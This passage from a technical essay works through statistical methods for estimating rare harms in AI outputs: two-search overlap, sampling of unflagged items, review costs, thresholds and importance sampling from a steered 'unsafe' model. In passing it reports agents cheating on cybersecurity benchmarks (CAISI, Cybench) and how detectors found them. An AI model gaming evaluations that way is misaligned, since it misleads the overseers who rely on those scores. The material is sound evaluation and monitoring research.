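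Since AI judges tend to miss the same items, an estimate from two of them will usually be too low. Searches that work in different ways, such as a monitor and a check of unusual scores, are a better pair. But if each mostly finds a different kind of case, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. With only 10 shared cases instead of 30, the formula gives a total of 140, even if the two searches have together found nearly every case.

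A third search, C, helps the evaluator detect such patterns by showing whether A and B overlap more than they should among the cases C found. *Estimating prevalence when the true disease status is incompletely ascertained* (Sasieni, 2001) proposes an analysis for three medical screening tests, but that analysis can't reveal a kind of case that all three tests miss.

### Reading what both searches passed

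The evaluator can fill in the empty cell of the table directly by having experts read a random sample of the items that both searches passed. With that sample, the evaluator no longer has to assume independence. Sasieni also considers this design in medical screening, where studies use two tests and determine the true disease status of a random sample of people who tested negative on both.

When harm is very rare, the range is much wider. Suppose experts check about 1,000 outputs flagged by the two searches of the invented collection and confirm 45 harms. They then read 1,000 of the remaining 99,000 outputs and find none. The upper bound is 341 harms, which is the 45 confirmed plus up to 296 among the remaining outputs. With one judge and the same sample size it was 338, so a second search lowers the bound no more than a better judge does.

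For more common behaviour, a modest sample is enough. If 6% of MALT's presumed benign runs are mislabelled, a random sample of 300 should contain about 18 mislabelled runs. Finding 18 would put the total among all 8,229 presumed benign runs between about 300 and 770. After analysing 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI suggested that a better review protocol could include this kind of sampling to put a statistical bound on how common a feature is.

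Sampling also works well in a small collection. Stein and colleagues' Cybench set contained 464 successful runs, of which they sorted 36 by hand. If people read a random 150 of the other 428 and found no cheating, an exact calculation for a pool of this size would give an upper limit of six missed cases. The total number of cheating runs would then be between 16 and 22, or 3.4% to 4.7% of the successful runs, whether or not Meerkat and other tools miss the same cases.

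## What the cases share, and when checking every flag is worth its cost

In all six cases, people make the final decision on whether an item is harmful, infected or relevant. The cases differ in how many flags people read and in what, if anything, they did about unflagged items. The table compares one example from each. The HIV row comes from *Using signal-to-cutoff ratios of HIV screening assay to predict HIV infection*, in which all 1,083 people with a positive first test had a confirmatory test.

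| Case | Items screened | Flags | Flags that people reviewed | How misses were handled | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash chatbot (Stamatis and colleagues) | 20,000 sessions | 800 | 344 (43%) | Random sample of 600 sessions | Clinicians recognise any failure they read |
| HIV screening | 396,679 people | 1,083 | All | Assumed sensitivity, in effect 100% | The first test misses almost nobody |
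| Legal review (Deal Genius) | At least 590,706 documents | Not reported | Not reported | Random sample of 2,397 from the discard pile | The reader recognises relevant documents |
| Clinical answers (Afrasyab) | 2,400 answers | 888 | Samples only | Enriched set of 72 answers | Harms in the enriched set are as easy to detect as ordinary ones |
| Ordering agent (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 rounds | 0 | None to review | An analyst read all 100 rounds | The analyst found every defect |
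| Agent cheating (CAISI, Cybench) | About 1,100 to 1,600 logs | Not reported | Every reported success | Nothing at first, later a second detector on other runs | The search covered every way of cheating |

Only the HIV row has both a count of the flags and a second test for each one. That study reports a prevalence of 0.21%, which is the 836 confirmed infections divided by everyone screened. If the first test caught only 95% of infections, it missed about 44 others.

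The random samples in the Ash and Deal Genius rows put an upper bound on the number of misses, whatever the sensitivity of the first screen. The analyst who read all 100 rounds of the ordering agent did better still, but nobody could do that for the other cases. The enriched set measures the judge's sensitivity but does not directly measure how much harm the judge missed in ordinary use.

### What a full check costs

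The judge in the Rockford case, according to The National Law Review, was willing to consider shifting costs from one side to the other. An evaluator can estimate the cost of checking flags before anyone reads one. With N items, harm rate π, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp,

expected flags = N × (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)).

The expert time needed is the number of flags multiplied by the number of reviewers per flag and the minutes each reviewer needs. The next table uses the judge from the invented collection, with a harm rate of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 80%. It assumes two experts spend five minutes each on every flag, though long conversations would take more time.

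| Items screened | Flags at 99.5% specificity | Expert hours | Hours at 95% specificity | Hours at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 108 | 18 | 168 | 5 |
| 1 million | 5,400 | 900 | 8,400 | 233 |
| 1 billion | 5.4 million | 900,000 | 8.4 million | 233,000 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, 900,000 hours is 500 years of work for one person.

Experts spend most of this time on false alarms. Of the 5,400 flags in a million outputs, only 400 are real harms. If no outputs were harmful, experts would still have 5,000 flags to read, and if twice as many were harmful, the review time would rise by only 7%. With this judge, false alarms outnumber real hits whenever the harm rate is below about 0.6%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would save three quarters of the time, while raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only 17 hours per million outputs.

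The HIV test shows how a very specific first screen reduces the number of follow-up checks. It wrongly flagged 247 of about 396,000 uninfected people, a specificity of 99.94%, so the programme ran only 1.3 confirmatory tests for each infection it found. At a specificity of 99.5%, it would have wrongly flagged about 1,980. In the invented collection, experts read 13.5 flags for each harm they find.

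The Ash audit shows how quickly review time can become a problem. Its September rule sent 276 of 10,000 sessions to clinicians, and its December rule sent 68. For a million sessions, with the same assumed reading time, clinicians would need about 4,600 hours under the September rule and about 1,100 under the December rule.

A second reader doubles the reading work but can change the count a great deal. When two annotators independently read 80 of the ordering agent's rounds, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on 8 other rounds, and according to Zhang and colleagues, 7 of those had real defects that one annotator had missed.

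A random sample from the unflagged pool doesn't need to grow with the collection, because 3/n does not depend on N. Reading 1,000 unflagged outputs takes two experts 167 hours in total, whether the pool holds 100,000 outputs or a billion. Attorney at Law Magazine's *Don't Clown Around with Null Sets* says the defendants in the Rockford case expected to produce millions of documents, but a sample of about 2,400 was enough to meet the margin of error in the order.

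For the same reason, nobody needs to read 5.4 million flags to estimate a harm rate. An evaluator can draw a million of the billion outputs at random, run the judge on those and have experts check all 5,400 flags. If they confirm 400, the estimated rate of harms the judge catches is 0.04%, with a 95% interval from about 0.036% to 0.044%. But nobody looks at the other 999 million outputs, in which the judge would have caught nearly 400,000 harms.

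### Raising the threshold

If experts can't review every flag, the evaluator can raise the threshold at which the judge flags an item. This removes mostly false alarms, but any real harms below the new threshold move into the unflagged pool. The next table shows the judge from the invented collection at two other thresholds, with made-up but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags | Harms caught | Harms missed |
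|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 99.9% | 130 | 30 | 20 |
| Middle | 80% | 99.5% | 540 | 40 | 10 |
| Low | 90% | 98% | 2,044 | 45 | 5 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 410 flags and catches ten more harms, so experts read 41 flags for each extra harm. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one means reading about 300 flags for each extra harm. Both require far less reading than checking unflagged outputs at random, where experts would read nearly 10,000 outputs to find one harm.

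Precision across all flags doesn't show these differences. At the low threshold it is 2.2%, or one harm per 45 flags, but the last 1,504 flags contain only one harm per 300 flags. The evaluator should therefore consider the precision of the flags closest to the threshold when setting it.

The upper bound on harm is a poor basis for choosing the threshold. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs contains no harms, the bound is 329 harms at the high threshold and 338 at both of the others. It would be lowest, at 299, for a judge that flagged nothing, because the experts would have no confirmed harms to add and the sample would probably still contain none.

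The way an evaluator combines several judges' scores also sets a threshold. CAISI had several AI reviewers rate their confidence in each detection from 1 to 10 and reported detections with an average of at least 5. If one reviewer gave an unusual kind of cheating a 9 and two others each gave it a 2, the average would be 4.3 and CAISI would not report the case. Using the highest score instead would keep it, along with every false alarm that any one reviewer rated 5 or higher.

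An evaluator who is short of expert time can also keep the lower threshold and have experts read only a random sample of the weaker flags. In the invented collection, experts could read all 130 flags above the high threshold and a random 100 of the 410 just below it. Each harm found in that sample would count as about four. This adds some sampling error to the estimate, but the ten harms among the 410 flags could still be counted, whereas a higher threshold would exclude them.

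### Flags or unflagged outputs?

In the invented audit, experts read all 540 flags and 1,000 unflagged outputs. They could instead read a random half of the flags and use the other 270 reviews on more unflagged outputs. If they confirm 20 harms among the 270 flags and find none among the 1,270 unflagged outputs, they know only that the flagged set contains at most 57 harms, where the full review showed exactly 40. But the upper bound on missed harms falls from 298 to 234.

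The next table compares four ways to divide 1,540 reviews. Each bound has 95% confidence on its own, and in all four the sample from the pool contains no harmful cases.

| Flags read | Unflagged outputs read | Harms confirmed | Bound on harms among flags | Bound on misses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 1,000 | 40 | 40 (exact) | 298 | 338 |
| 270 | 1,270 | 20 | 57 | 234 | 291 |
| 100 | 1,440 | 7 | 69 | 207 | 276 |
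| 0 | 1,540 | 0 | 540 | 193 | 733 |

The comparison makes the two middle rows look slightly better than they should, because both of the bounds in each row can fail and the evaluator has to split the 5% allowance for error between them. With 1% for the flags and 4% for the pool, the sums rise to about 316 and 305. These are still lower than 338, so a full check isn't the best use of expert time if the only aim is a low upper bound.

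The last row is the worst because the evaluator has to treat every unread flag as a possible harm. It also shows when checking flags matters for the bound at all. With F flags and a bound of u on the harmful share of the pool, the most harm the collection could contain is

- F + (N − F) × u before anyone reads the flags
- H + (N − F) × u after experts have read them all and confirmed H.

A full check therefore lowers the bound by F − H, which is at most F/N as a share of the collection. The pool still adds about 3/n when F is a small part of N, so a full check can tighten the bound much only if F/N is not small compared with 3/n.

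In the invented audit, F/N is 0.54% and 3/n is 0.30%, so the full check lowers the bound substantially, from 838 harms to 338. Suppose a stricter judge had flagged only 50 outputs. Counting all 50 as harmful would give a bound of 349, and a full check that confirmed 30 would lower it only to 329. If reviewers had instead sampled 10,000 unflagged outputs and found no harms, the same check would lower the bound from 80 to 60, a much larger proportional reduction.

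The evaluator could also ignore the flags and read 1,540 outputs drawn from the whole collection. If these were all harmless, the bound would be 194, lower than any sum in the table. But with 50 harms in the collection, the sample would contain none of them less than half the time. One harm in the sample would raise the bound to about 308, and two to about 408. This method also finds fewer than one harm on average, while checking every flag finds 40.

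### Reasons to check every flag anyway

Reading only half the flags improves precision very little. The standard error of the estimated total is about 32 harms if experts read all the flags and 29 if they read half and move the other reviews to the pool. Nearly all of that error comes from the pool in both cases. With half the flags unread, the evaluator also loses the exact count of 40, the only figure in the audit with no sampling error.

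A stronger reason to check every flag is to find the people who were harmed. If each harmful output affected one user, checking half the flags would identify 20 of those users and miss another 20 whose conversations are already on the evaluator's list. The 270 reviews moved to the pool would probably find nobody, since they have less than a 3% chance of including even one of the ten misses. A company that intends to contact harmed users, or to fix what went wrong in each conversation, has to read every flag.

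With a full check, the evaluator also doesn't have to assume that the judge's precision is the same as in an earlier audit. Among the Ash sessions that clinicians read, precision was 16% in September and 51% in December, after the researchers had raised the threshold. If the researchers had applied the September figure to December's 68 sessions, they would have estimated that 11 involved real risk, whereas clinicians found 35. Reading a random sample of the new flags would also avoid this error.

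However, the value of checking every flag depends on what the flags catch. In an earlier set of 381 test rounds, the ordering agent's gate failed 121, and Zhang and colleagues found that the agent had returned no response in any of them. An expert who read all 121 would have learned nothing about wrong orders. The judge had also written notes about the quality of 144 other rounds, all of which passed the gate. The first 20 flags would have been enough to reveal the problem, and the expert would have learned more by using the remaining time to read rounds that passed.

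### Sampling by the judge's score

When experts can read neither all the flags nor a large sample of the pool, the evaluator has to replace some of the reading with assumptions. The mildest assumption concerns the judge's score. If the judge gives a probability of harm and not just a verdict, experts can read a larger share of the items with high scores and a smaller share of the rest. Each harm they find then counts as one divided by its item's chance of being read, so a harm in an item with a one-in-four chance counts as four.

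A standard rule for dividing the reviews gives each group a share proportional to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's harm rate. For the invented collection, this assigns about 190 of the 1,540 reviews to the flags and 1,350 to the pool. The evaluator has to guess both harm rates first, but the guesses affect only the estimate's precision.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) sort items into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence and can assign more labels to the groups where the labels are less certain. Equal-sized groups are too coarse for rare harm. If the invented collection were split into five groups of 20,000, all 540 flags could fall into one group with more than 19,000 unflagged outputs. Giving the flags their own group would be better.

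The estimate remains right on average as long as every item has some chance of selection. It becomes more precise only if the harms are where the judge's score suggests. Suppose 1,000 unflagged outputs scored close to the threshold, and experts read 500 of these and 500 of the other 98,460. If they find no harm, the second group alone could still contain up to 588 misses. With 1,000 reviews spread evenly over the pool, the limit for the whole pool was 298. Concentrating reviews near the threshold therefore finds more harm but sets a looser limit on how much could remain undetected.

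Chen and colleagues' formulas for correcting a judge assume that items are chosen at random for expert labeling. An evaluator who picks items by score and then uses those formulas without weights will get a biased estimate.

### Calibration sets that adapt to the judge

The Rogan-Gladen correction needs a calibration set, and Lee and colleagues reduce the number of labels required by allocating them adaptively. The evaluator starts with a small pilot, for example ten items that people judged correct and ten they judged incorrect. The method uses the pilot to estimate roughly which kind of error the judge makes more often, then calculates how many more items of each kind to label to make the confidence interval as short as possible.

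For harm, the two kinds are harmful and harmless outputs. By the variance formula in the paper, the best ratio of harmless to harmful labels is

(1 − π)/π × √(Sp(1 − Sp)) / √(Se(1 − Se)).

For the invented collection, this ratio is about 350 to one. With 1,000 labels, the evaluator would use 997 on harmless outputs and three on harmful ones, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Even then, the standard error would be about 0.28 percentage points, more than five times the harm rate of 0.05%. Adaptive allocation makes the best use of a given number of labels, but 1,000 is still far too few when harm is this rare.

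The pilot has its own problems when harm is rare. Experts would have to read about 20,000 outputs to find ten harmful ones by random sampling. A judge with 99.5% specificity would raise no false alarms on ten harmless outputs 95% of the time, so the pilot could not distinguish it from a judge with 99.9% specificity, which would raise only a fifth as many.

Taking the harmful examples from elsewhere or reusing a calibration set for a new model again requires assuming that the judge's sensitivity carries over. Fiedler points out that the evaluator needs labels from each model to check this assumption, which offsets some of the labelling work that reuse avoids. He recommends reporting the difference in the judge's quality between the models, with a confidence interval. Reuse requires an interval that includes zero, but such an interval does not prove that reuse is safe, because a small set of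 labels will often give an interval wide enough to include zero.

### Limits on the judge's errors

Some evaluators are willing to assume a range for the judge's error rates. In the simplest case, if experts confirm 40 harms and the judge's sensitivity is assumed to be at least 50%, the total is at most about 80 harms, before allowing for chance. This limit depends entirely on the assumption, and the audit can't show that the judge catches half of all harms.

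Shen and colleagues derive the limits from data. They use a small set of items with human labels and a much larger set that only the judge has scored. From the first set, they calculate a range for the judge's sensitivity and one for its false-alarm rate, each with a 75% probability of containing the true value. They then choose the harm rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make all the data most probable, keeping the last two within their ranges.

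The limits keep a small calibration set from producing absurd error rates. They also add some bias when a range is wrong, which will happen about a quarter of the time for each range. Shen and colleagues accept this bias because the estimates vary less. In their tests, the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with few labels.

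In the Ash audit, the judge caught six of six cases, so the method would put the judge's sensitivity between about 74% and 98%. Finding three failures would then suggest a total of three or four. This sensitivity range is narrower than the exact 95% interval of 54% to 100%, but mostly because it is less likely to be right.

The limits are least trustworthy when harm is rarest. If the labelled set contains no harmful items, the method still gives a sensitivity range of 12.5% to 87.5%, because it starts by treating all values as equally likely and then cuts off an eighth at each end. With 40 confirmed harms, a sensitivity of 12.5% gives an upper limit of 320 harms in total, which can look reassuring even though no evidence supports it.

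### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

The other methods all start from outputs that a model has already produced, in which harm is rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, change the model to make harm more common. They want to know how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a particular query, and a single answer is weak evidence of this. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful queries, but 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts.

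Their method works as follows:

1. Compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference to the activations while the model writes. This is called activation steering, and it makes harmful answers more likely.
2. Bring the unsafe model closer to the original, by blending the two or by letting the original take over after the first few words. Choose the settings that give the most stable estimates on a small part of the queries.
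3. Sample answers from the unsafe model and have a judge decide which are harmful.
4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, then average over all the samples.

The last step is called importance sampling. Suppose the unsafe model gives harmful answers in 50 of 500 samples, and each of these answers is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50/1,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, Angell and colleagues matched the results of sampling directly from the original model.

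The method assumes that the unsafe model can produce every answer that the original can. Blending in some of the original model guarantees this in theory. In practice, if the original gives a kind of harmful answer that steering does not make more common, 500 samples will probably contain none of it and the estimate will be too low.

It also treats the judge's verdicts as correct, so it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers. With a specificity of 99.5%, a query that never led to harm would get an estimate of about 0.5%, fifty times the one in 10,000 above. The judge in the study must make far fewer false alarms than this on such queries, because about 82% of the queries for another model, Olmo-3-7B, produced no flag in 10,000 attempts. That would be practically impossible with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The judge's misses are harder to assess, because a harmful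 answer that it passes adds nothing to the estimate.

Experts could help with both errors, since 500 answers, 50 of them harmful, are few enough to read in full. In the invented collection, they would have to read all 100,000 outputs to find 50 harms. With the 500 answers, they could replace the judge's verdicts with their own and also measure its sensitivity. That sensitivity would apply to ordinary outputs only if steering produces harms like those the original model produces by itself.

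The result is also a risk per query, not a harm rate for real traffic. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They use the results for many queries to predict the average and worst-case risk of untested queries. To turn such predictions into a harm rate, a developer must also know how often real users send each kind of query.
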